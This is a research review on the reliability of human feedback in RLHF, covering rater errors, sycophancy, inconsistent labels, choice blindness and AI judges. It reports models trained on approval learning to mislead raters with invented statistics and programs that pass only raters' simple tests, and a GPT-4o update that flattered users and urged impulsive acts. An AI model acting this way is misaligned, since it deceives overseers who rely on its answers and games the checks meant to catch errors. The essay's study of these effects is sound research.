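Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model's mistakes become harder to spot once developers train it to win people's approval, which none of the studies above shows. They used two tasks with known answers and measured how raters' accuracy changed after this training. The first task was QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), in which the model picked one of two answers to a question about the passage and argued for it. Three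 to five people with no time limit had established the right answer. The second task used programming problems from a collection called APPS. A program counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests, 34 on average.

The raters were fairly well qualified. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers, mainly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a trial round. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students, all experienced in Python. Raters had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question, $1.50 for a wrong one, and $9 for a correct and fully confident verdict on a program.

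Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a task-specific reward model, fitted to people's verdicts on arguments of the same kind, and another with a general reward model, fitted to Arena visitors' votes. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated raters in a pilot, who wrote two or three simple tests per program. Passing those two tests correlated more strongly with the raters' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

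Each rater then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The last column below covers only questions the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before → after | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
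| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the model's answers were right. On the reading task, raters judging the model trained with the task-specific reward did worse than chance. Raters put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes in both cases, and on programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

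The same raters made more errors after training because their error rate depends on the answers as well as on the people judging them. Suppose that half of a model's wrong answers are clumsy, so that raters accept only 10% of them, and half are plausible, so that raters accept 70%. Raters then accept 40% of the wrong answers overall. Training on their approval makes the clumsy ones rarer, because these score badly, but it doesn't discourage the plausible ones that raters accept. If only a tenth of the wrong answers are still clumsy after training, the same raters will accept 64%. These figures were invented to be close to the real 41% and 65%, but the error rate can rise in this way whenever some errors are easier to spot than others.

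Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic figures, and the rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The model's programs also became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs passed. One program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The model's clearer attempt before training had passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

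As a check, the researchers also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than when the reward imitated human approval. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, not reinforcement learning itself.

In theory, the same thing can happen to a sensible rater who sees only part of what the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, training on such a rater's feedback will always produce a policy that makes its performance look better than it is, goes to excessive lengths to impress the rater, or both.

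### The dispute over Wen and colleagues' experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, accept that feedback training can reward misleading answers, but they argue that bugs in the code exaggerated the effect. They found that the code cut the reading passages so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the passage. The model being trained could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so training could only improve how convincing an argument sounded.

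Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward. They gave the full passages to both the model being trained and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the trained model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they kept the new model but shortened its passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy was barely above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

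They did not repeat the tests with human raters, try the task-specific reward or retrain the programming model. They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. They said that popular training software often cuts long texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long document.

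The second point is reasonable, since a rater with three minutes can't read the whole passage, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lack the passage. The experiment therefore best represents a model that can't find the answer, rated by someone who can't check it. The measured rater errors are real, and the trained answers did fool more raters. But Wen and colleagues did not establish that ordinary feedback training has this effect when the model can find the right answer. Chandna and colleagues' result suggests that in that case the model may mostly learn to be right.

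### A liking for agreement

Flattery differs from the other causes because a rater can recognise it and still prefer it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

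The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory, had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a small trial before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

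The clicks may have accurately recorded what people liked at the time. OpenAI's mistake was to treat them as a measure of what was good for those people. An AI judge that only recorded preferences would have repeated that mistake, even if it predicted every click correctly.

Two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) have since measured this preference directly. In the first, 804 people read about a personal dispute and imagined being the person who had asked an AI about it. Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong. Some participants then read an AI response that took the person's side, and others read one that agreed with the Reddit users. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

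In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and trusted the AI more. Those who received them also felt more in the right (by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second) and were less willing to make amends (by 28% and 10%). A Reddit vote is a rough standard for who was wrong, and the real conflicts in the second experiment had no outside verdict, so some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

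*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives some idea of why people make this choice. After short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% of 500 participants wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A preference label would record only which chatbot each participant chose.

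People seem to recognize sycophancy when asked about it directly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. The difference was 2.32 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a highly sycophantic bot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time.

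How much this taste affects training data is less clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three public collections of human choices, including Anthropic's crowdworker data and votes from Arena. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose sycophantic answers about 50% of the time, while AI judges chose them 75–85% of the time. This suggests that replacing those raters with an AI judge would have led to more flattery.

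Part of the difference may be that ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages, so any praise is directed at them, whereas paid raters read strangers' chats. Chandna and colleagues warn against treating the two kinds of feedback as the same. But whose conversation it is can't explain the whole difference, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment only imagined themselves in the dispute and still preferred the sycophantic response.

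The harm from sycophancy also varies with the task. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested chatbots under conversational pressure on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A chatbot instructed to put accuracy before agreement got 81.9% right, one without special instructions got 59.6%, and a strongly sycophantic one got 8.7%. But when people used the chatbots for help with writing, the quality of the finished texts did not differ significantly.

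### Strain, and answers from another chatbot

A rater's judgement may also change during a working day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long periods of stressful or distressing work could make raters favour different answers, such as warmer and more immediately validating ones. A reward model would then learn an average of what people prefer in different states. If many raters work under the same strain, averaging their ratings may not remove the effect, because they share it.

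For example, rested raters might choose the careful warfarin answer 60% of the time, and raters who have spent hours on disturbing material only 35%, because the comforting answer appeals to them more. If half the labels come from each group, the careful answer wins 47.5% of comparisons and ends up with the lower score. Measuring agreement between raters would not reveal the problem if they were all equally worn out.

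This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose tests but report no measured effect, and they say that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content rather than people who compare chatbot answers. Public datasets often include the time of each label but rarely what the rater had been looking at beforehand, so the companies that run the rating work are in the best position to test the hypothesis.

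Other raters use a chatbot to do the judging, as some of Mercor's contractors did. Wen and colleagues dropped programming raters who submitted verdicts in ChatGPT's style, and disabled copying in their interface so that the rest could not paste the code into ChatGPT. They do not report how many raters they caught. If this is common, human labels will contain errors that AI judges share, and an AI judge's high agreement with human raters may partly be agreement with another AI.

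Even raters who use AI openly can rely on it too much. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task shifted their answers towards an AI's suggestions, and leaves open whether specialists would be less influenced. In an experiment for *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions, then saw an AI's answers and how confident it was. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but their confidence rose twice as much, from 69% to 85%, so they became more overconfident. The same risk arises when developers give raters AI critiques to help them find errors.

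### What better working conditions change

Raters are good at judging what they can see on the page. In Hosking and colleagues' study, when one of two answers was to the wrong question, raters gave it the lower mark more than 97% of the time. They agreed closely on whether an answer was a refusal (0.94 on a measure that corrects for chance) but less on whether it contained factual errors (0.64).

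Raters can often judge correctness if they have the relevant material. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters could see the source text while they compared pairs of answers. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good, and in 41 of the other 57 they preferred the answer that an AI judge had scored as more correct. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 59% to 82%.

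A reference answer helps more, because the rater then only has to compare two texts. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), master's students in science and engineering checked solutions to maths problems against a reference answer, and their verdicts matched GPT-4o mini's 91–95% of the time. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar protocol, in which raters see the right answer, put correctness first and consider style only to break ties. They can also declare a tie or say that they cannot judge. But developers need feedback on many questions for which nobody has written a reference answer.

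More time would probably have helped Wen and colleagues' readers a great deal. Reading 3,700 words in three minutes means reading about five times faster than normal. The people who set the answer key were also ordinary readers, but they could take as long as they liked. Much of the 41–43% error rate before training may therefore be due to the time limit, although the researchers tried only one limit per task and cannot say how much. The bonus for correct verdicts did not make up for the lack of time.

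Training raters and hiring experts both help, provided that the training teaches the right thing and the experts really are experts. The *BeaverTails* raters learned to apply the researchers' standards, whether or not those were right. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tests whether people can tell if "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English got 68.5% right, those who did not got 69.0%, and local students with a background in the subject got 80.8%. The paper suggests that the recruitment site's question about expertise in English failed to identify people who knew linguistics. A developer who wants a pharmacist's opinion would do better to test applicants on drug interactions than to ask whether they know about medicine, though even qualified experts sometimes disagree.

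These measures are unlikely to do much about flattery, since people can recognise it and still like it. Asking raters a different question might help. In the experiment with three chatbots, people who chose the challenging one were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say theirs gave the most objective advice. So a developer who asks which chatbot gave the most objective advice may get a different winner from one who asks which chatbot people want to keep talking to.

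## Ratings with no settled preference behind them

The warfarin rater prefers the wrong answer but would probably pick it again tomorrow, so a recording judge has a stable preference to predict. Other ratings are much weaker evidence of a preference. One participant in PRISM scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In that exchange, a user said "Hello" and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" A judge could match any one of these scores without capturing anything about what the participant likes.

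*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have worked hard to combine people's preferences but have done very little to check that ratings express preferences. It draws on survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers, and many seemed to have no opinion. Psychologists later found that people who do care about a question often work out their preference while answering it, so the wording affects their answers. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

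### Four things behind a label

A preference label looks the same whatever produced it. The differences appear when someone asks the rater again or gives them more information.

| Behind the label | Example | Asking the same rater again | Telling the rater more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistaken preference | Picking the cheerful warfarin answer | Same choice | The choice changes |
| A preference built on the spot | Scoring a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time | Depends on wording and on what comes to mind | The rater may settle on a view |
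| No opinion | Scoring the reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Almost anything | Little to change |
| A disagreement about values | Two raters differ over printing a slur in a song lyric | Each repeats their choice | They may still differ |

Ghafouri and colleagues define "genuine" preferences as settled ones and have no separate category for mistaken preferences. The warfarin rater, who picks B every time, would pass their tests. Their categories do include faulty measurement, which covers raters who misread the page or the scale. One PRISM participant rated a reply that merely repeated the user's message 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.

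They propose four tests of whether a preference is settled: repeating a question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, and asking several questions that involve the same value. If one rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative and another consistently takes it to mean comforting, none of these tests would reveal the difference. Interviews and statistical comparisons between groups of raters can reveal it.

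Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express a similar idea as a sum:

observed label = true label + difficulty of the item + the rater's lasting tendencies + passing noise

If the same rater labels the same item twice, only the last term changes. Repetition therefore exposes distraction and tiredness but not a lack of medical training. Chew and colleagues also describe a version in which each rater has their own true label, and a test of which version fits a dataset better. Real differences and mistakes can occur together. When annotators in *VariErr NLI* (2024) checked their own and each other's labels and reasons, they often found that some apparent differences of interpretation were errors.

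### What the tests found

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for near-identical prompts that the same person had rated more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, about 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. They also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. Raters were probably less inconsistent than this suggests, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers, and a rater can reasonably give two different answers different scores.

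The researchers examined 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were the same but the scores differed, by 35 points on average. They attributed 25 cases to having no opinion, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, 4 to faulty measurement and 1 to a real but unsettled view. They classified the cases by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were predictably classed as "no opinion". So was a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching, which one person scored 89 and 15, though that person may have doubted the facts on one occasion. The 44 cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, so they don't show how common such ratings are.

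The second dataset was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100. Many of the requests were deliberately borderline. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. This is good evidence that wording matters, though it comes from only three pairs, which a single researcher judged to be equivalent.

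To find out whether inconsistency affects the overall scores, the researchers measured how much each person's scores varied within a topic, such as self-harm, compared with that person's scores on randomly chosen requests. People with less variation counted as more consistent. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract presents the 13.2-point gap as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters.

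The paper's other headline figure is that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Its appendix reports simulations with panels of five raters. Of the 150 verdicts, 17 (11%) flip when the panels come only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 flip when they come only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two.

Even the 11% is hard to interpret. PluriHarms contains both mild and severe requests on the same topic, so a rater who notices the difference will give more varied scores than one who marks everything about self-harm as dangerous. The measure may therefore count some careful raters as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

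Some of the disagreement in PluriHarms is clearly more than noise. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm scores. They also found that models predicted ratings better when adapted to the individual rater, which would not happen if people were answering at random. But traits such as education and politics explained only about 2% of the variation, so they are little help in predicting how someone will rate a particular request.

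### Weak preferences and coin tosses

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This figure was 74% when they had first rated their preferred answer much better and 59% when they had rated it slightly better.

Labels can still be useful despite these reversals. Somebody who picks A 75% of the time has a real leaning towards A, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a gap of 1.1 between the scores of A and B. If asked twice, they will still give two different answers 37.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a leaning can be defensible, but worry that the leaning looks the same as having no opinion or reacting to the wording.

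Leaving ties aside, people would produce the 68% if they leaned 80–20 on every pair, but also if 36% of their choices were completely firm and the other 64% were coin tosses. Asking about each pair twice can't distinguish these cases, but asking ten times could. An 80–20 leaning would produce splits of around eight to two on every pair, while the mixture would produce unanimous results on some pairs and splits near five to five on the rest.

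Ties make people look less consistent than they are. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they contradicted each other just 10% of the time. In most of their disagreements, one person saw a tie and the other had a preference. A form without a tie option would have recorded some of these near-ties as opposite preferences.

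Many judgements are also easy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers, and the correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.967. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that people have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Ratings with no settled preference behind them come mostly from close calls and questions about values, and a dataset's average agreement can hide them if most of its pairs are easy.

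### Secretly swapped choices

In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained why they had chosen the face they had been handed, an effect called choice blindness.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same deception with AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. After each of ten comparisons, a new page showed the chosen answer by itself and asked for a reason. On four of those ten, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice.

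Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

The participants' written reasons make the result less striking. In 42 cases (21%) the reasons fitted the swapped answer, as in the Lucifer example. In 69 cases (35%) they fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen, so some of the original preference survived even though the participant hadn't objected to the swap. In another 71 cases they were too vague to fit either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Nine participants who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

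The 91% is also not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because the swaps came after people had chosen, when an ordinary rating platform would already have stored the correct label. Someone can forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked and still choose the same one again. Wu didn't repeat the comparisons to check this, and lists it as future work. Developers still have reason to distrust written explanations as a check on labels, since in a fifth of the swaps people gave reasons for an answer they had rejected.

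Wu then tested fifteen AI judges on 200 pairs. Each judge chose an answer and explained why, and the experimenter calmly replied as if it had chosen the other one. Nine judges accepted the false claim no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The judges could check their earlier explanations, which were still in the conversation. When Wu had them choose without explaining, four judges became much easier to fool, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six still caught nearly every false claim.

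The judges did far worse under social pressure. The experimenter correctly stated the judge's choice, then called the other answer much better and asked the judge to reconsider. The median judge switched to the other answer 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen judges, because a coding error spoiled the test for two. All fifteen are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

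Whether a judge is wrong to give in to pressure depends on its job. If it is supposed to record the preference of the rater who is pressing it, "I think B is much better" is excellent evidence, and the judge should change its verdict. A judge meant to decide for itself fails if it gives in on the warfarin question without a new argument about the drugs. The problem mainly concerns systems in which people discuss cases with the judge, since in an ordinary pipeline the judge gives one verdict and nobody argues with it.

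### Why accuracy hid the damage

Wu's third experiment measured how unreliable labels affect a reward model. It used two small models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), and about 160,000 comparisons from the same Anthropic data. Wu randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels before training, then tested the reward models on comparisons with unaltered labels.

Developers often test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people chose. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average gap between the scores shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

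Accuracy does not reflect this because it depends only on which score is higher. In the earlier warfarin calculation, flipping 30% of the labels at random cut the gap between the scores from 1 to 0.37, but the correct answer still scored higher, so accuracy would not have changed.

Developers can partly make up for a smaller gap by weakening the KL penalty, so Wu's stronger evidence comes from a test that depends only on how the reward model ranks answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on corrupted labels picked the answer it scored highest, and the reward model trained on the original labels then scored that pick. The improvement over a random pick shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Even then, the corrupted model's scores for its own picks kept rising as it chose from more answers,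 so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps left the reward model largely intact, while reversing them on the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed its signal. This is worrying because the three-day retest suggests that people are least consistent on close calls. However, Wu reversed every label in the small-gap group, and the retest doesn't show that people reverse nearly that many of their close calls.

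### Three psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists each scored the same 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages. After a 90-minute session to practise with the scales, they worked independently, rating every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

The ICC, the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between answers, ranged from 0.087 for how clearly an answer set out the chatbot's limits to 0.295 for active listening. Values below 0.40 are considered poor by a common rule of thumb. Raters disagreed especially about suicide and self-harm, with average deviations of 0.60 and 0.57 points, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. They disagreed as much about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations as about those on suicide. These differences are modest on a five-point scale,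 and the ICC may be low partly because the answers were similar.

The disagreement about the chatbot's limits was much greater. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2. Of the 170 answers that a second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2.

In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their scores. The strict one, who stressed the variety of users' cultures and circumstances, gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The third worried that a safe but cold answer would make people close the chat and never try again. The interviews suggest that each psychiatrist was applying a standard they could defend, though the scores alone could also have come from misreading the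 scale.

Expert raters have a standard to apply when their training has taught them the answer to the question. A pharmacist learns whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. A psychiatrist learns a great deal about suicide, but that training doesn't settle how far to risk driving a user away for the sake of an extra warning. The psychiatrists also couldn't see what happened to the user afterwards, and one said that there is no objective test for a good response.

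With only three raters, the study can show that qualified people may disagree this much, which is all that Jafari and colleagues claim in calling it an existence proof. It cannot show how often psychiatrists in general disagree this much. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so we do not know how consistent each one's judgements were. One part of the evidence for three coherent outlooks is also weaker. The paper treats the strict psychiatrist's high harm scores as further strictness, but elsewhere it describes 5 as the best score on every scale, which would make those scores lenient.

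A better rating form can remove some of the disagreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations involving different levels of suicide risk. The form asked about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Krippendorff's alpha among the clinicians was 0.77, and all three agreed on 75% of ratings. An AI judge matched their consensus with an alpha of 0.81. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the benchmark, attributes the judge's agreement with clinicians partly to narrower questions.

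The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the benchmark, and received feedback during the study, which probably also helped them agree. More importantly, whoever writes a specific form settles some disputes before the rating starts. All three of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists could say whether a chatbot had mentioned being an AI, but the form's writer would decide whether it should have.

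### Ask again, abstain, keep the spread or decide

One label per pair is not enough for a judge to distinguish the four cases, so the developer first has to collect some repeated ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, which they estimate would add 5–10% to the cost.

If preferences change with the wording or the occasion, the developer should ask raters again, in different words and with the answers in a different order. An AI judge meant to record preferences can then try to predict how often raters pick each answer. Narrower questions may also help. Raters who waver over a neutral answer about Kanye West might be more consistent when asked whether it was balanced and whether it answered the question. Running the AI judge again can't replace asking raters again, because it tests only the judge's own consistency, which is also limited. In *Rating Roulette*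 (2025), the most reliable AI judge gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of cases from a chatbot benchmark.

If raters have no opinion, a judge meant to record their preferences should abstain or report a tie, because forcing it to choose would add random choices to the training data. But a judge meant to exercise its own judgement need not abstain on a factual question just because the raters have no view. For example, the explanation of geocaching was correct whether its rater gave it a score of 89 or 15.

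When raters hold settled but mistaken factual beliefs, as with warfarin, only a judge that exercises its own judgement, rather than recording their preferences, can choose the right answer. To do so, it needs better evidence than the raters had.

If people disagree about values, the judge should preserve the range of views. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, so that each rating is recorded with the outlook behind it, and sending the most disputed cases to people. But a chatbot can send a suicidal user only one reply, which will either include or omit the reminder that it is an AI. The judge can report that psychiatrists are split on including the reminder, but it is setting policy if it picks a side.

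## A judge that predicts what the rater would say

A recording judge has to guess a verdict the rater hasn't given yet. Its developer can train it on a whole group's labels, show it one person's past choices, or train it to tell many raters apart.

An ordinary reward model is already a recording judge for a group. It scores an answer to a prompt without any information about the rater, and developers test it by measuring its pairwise accuracy on unseen comparisons.

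Pooling everyone's labels makes predictions less accurate when people differ consistently. Suppose half the raters pick a 40-word answer over a 400-word one 90% of the time, and the other half pick the long one just as reliably. Each answer wins half the comparisons, so the reward model scores them equally and can predict a rater's choice correctly only half the time. A judge that took into account which half a rater belonged to would be right 90% of the time.

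A chat model can also record a group's preferences without any special training. With the best prompts Lee and colleagues tried, AI labels matched human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. Larger models did better, and the smallest one tried matched only 62.7% of the summary labels. Worked examples helped only on harmlessness.

Lee and colleagues say that 78% is good in absolute terms, because human raters agreed with each other on 73–77% of the same kind of summaries. But they kept only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, which are probably easier. Easier cases can raise agreement considerably. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), an AI judge making a two-way choice matched the human raters 93% of the time when all five gave a chatbot's reply the same score, but 75.5% of the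 time when only two of the five agreed on the winning score.

### One rater at a time

To imitate a single rater, a developer can put that person's earlier verdicts in the judge's prompt. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 verdicts from 32 trained annotators on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Annotators could prefer either of two answers or stay neutral. Afterwards, they watched a replay of their session and explained their choices aloud. The judge saw up to eight of a rater's past verdicts, sometimes with these explanations or a log of clicks. It first predicted whether the rater would have a preference, and then which answer they would prefer.

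The recommended version, which was given eight example verdicts with their explanations, predicted correctly 58.1% of the time on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness. The same model without examples scored 48.2% and 50.0%. The explanations helped most, while the click logs often made predictions worse.

Some of the improvement came from using the rater's own examples, which across all versions beat other raters' examples by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But the method did not reliably beat always guessing that rater's most common verdict. On items where the rater disagreed with the majority, it was right only about 36% of the time, and picking one of the three options at random would score 33%. The paper compares the method's result on those items with that of a judge predicting the majority verdict, which would score zero.

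Other designs train one model on many people's labels and tell it something about each person. Jury learning predicts jurors' labels this way, though its claim to give jurors authority is contestable. VPL compresses a user's earlier comparisons into a short code that changes the scores, while PAL describes each user as a blend of a few typical users. SynthesizeMe writes a description of the user from their past choices and adds it to the judge's prompt. The last three methods all produce a score or a choice for a particular user.

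*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on pairs of answers to users' questions. VPL was right 58–67% of the time, depending on the subject, and PAL about 50%. An ordinary reward model trained for the same test was right 58–61% of the time. The comparison disadvantaged the personalised methods, because they normally learn from several questions per user and the dataset had only one.

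The test also provides little evidence about real choices, because the users never chose between the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to cover the points a user cared about and another to avoid them. The researchers' annotators gave the first kind higher marks for general helpfulness (4.97 against 4.30 out of 5 on society and culture), although the researchers say the two differ only in how well they suit the user. That may help explain why Gemini 3 Flash got up to 75.9% right without any information about the user.

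Real ratings of personalised answers are harder to predict. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained reward models and strong AI judges reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. The human annotators agreed only moderately with one another. The paper suggests that the user should ideally be the judge.

### Equal win rates from different labels

Developers mostly care about the policy that training produces, so Lee and colleagues trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels. They used Google's PaLM 2 models, which are now long out of date. On summaries, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting policy 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. When evaluators compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred each half the time.

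This was good evidence that AI labels could train a policy people liked, but it doesn't show that the judge recorded the raters' preferences. The AI labels contradicted 22% of the human ones, even on pairs where the human was confident.

Similar win rates can hide such differences because they are averages. If two policies beat the starting policy on 71 and 73 posts out of 100, they may have won on as few as 44 of the same posts. They can also win for different reasons. Lee and colleagues noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes made things up, such as a writer's age, while the one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A check of 70 examples found no significant difference in quality, so these observations are only impressions.

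Two labellers can also disagree when their preferences are identical. If each independently picks the better answer 73% of the time, they will agree on only 61% of pairs. But with enough labels, a reward model fitted to either labeller's choices would learn the same gap of 1 between the answers' scores, and training would produce the same policy. Low agreement is therefore not always a problem for training, although in one comparison Lee and colleagues found that labels closer to the human ones produced a better policy.

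Evaluators judged 88% of answers to be harmless when the policy was trained on AI labels, and 76% when it was trained on human labels. The differences between the AI judge's labels and the raters' seem to have helped here, but a judge meant to record what raters prefer isn't supposed to disagree with them.

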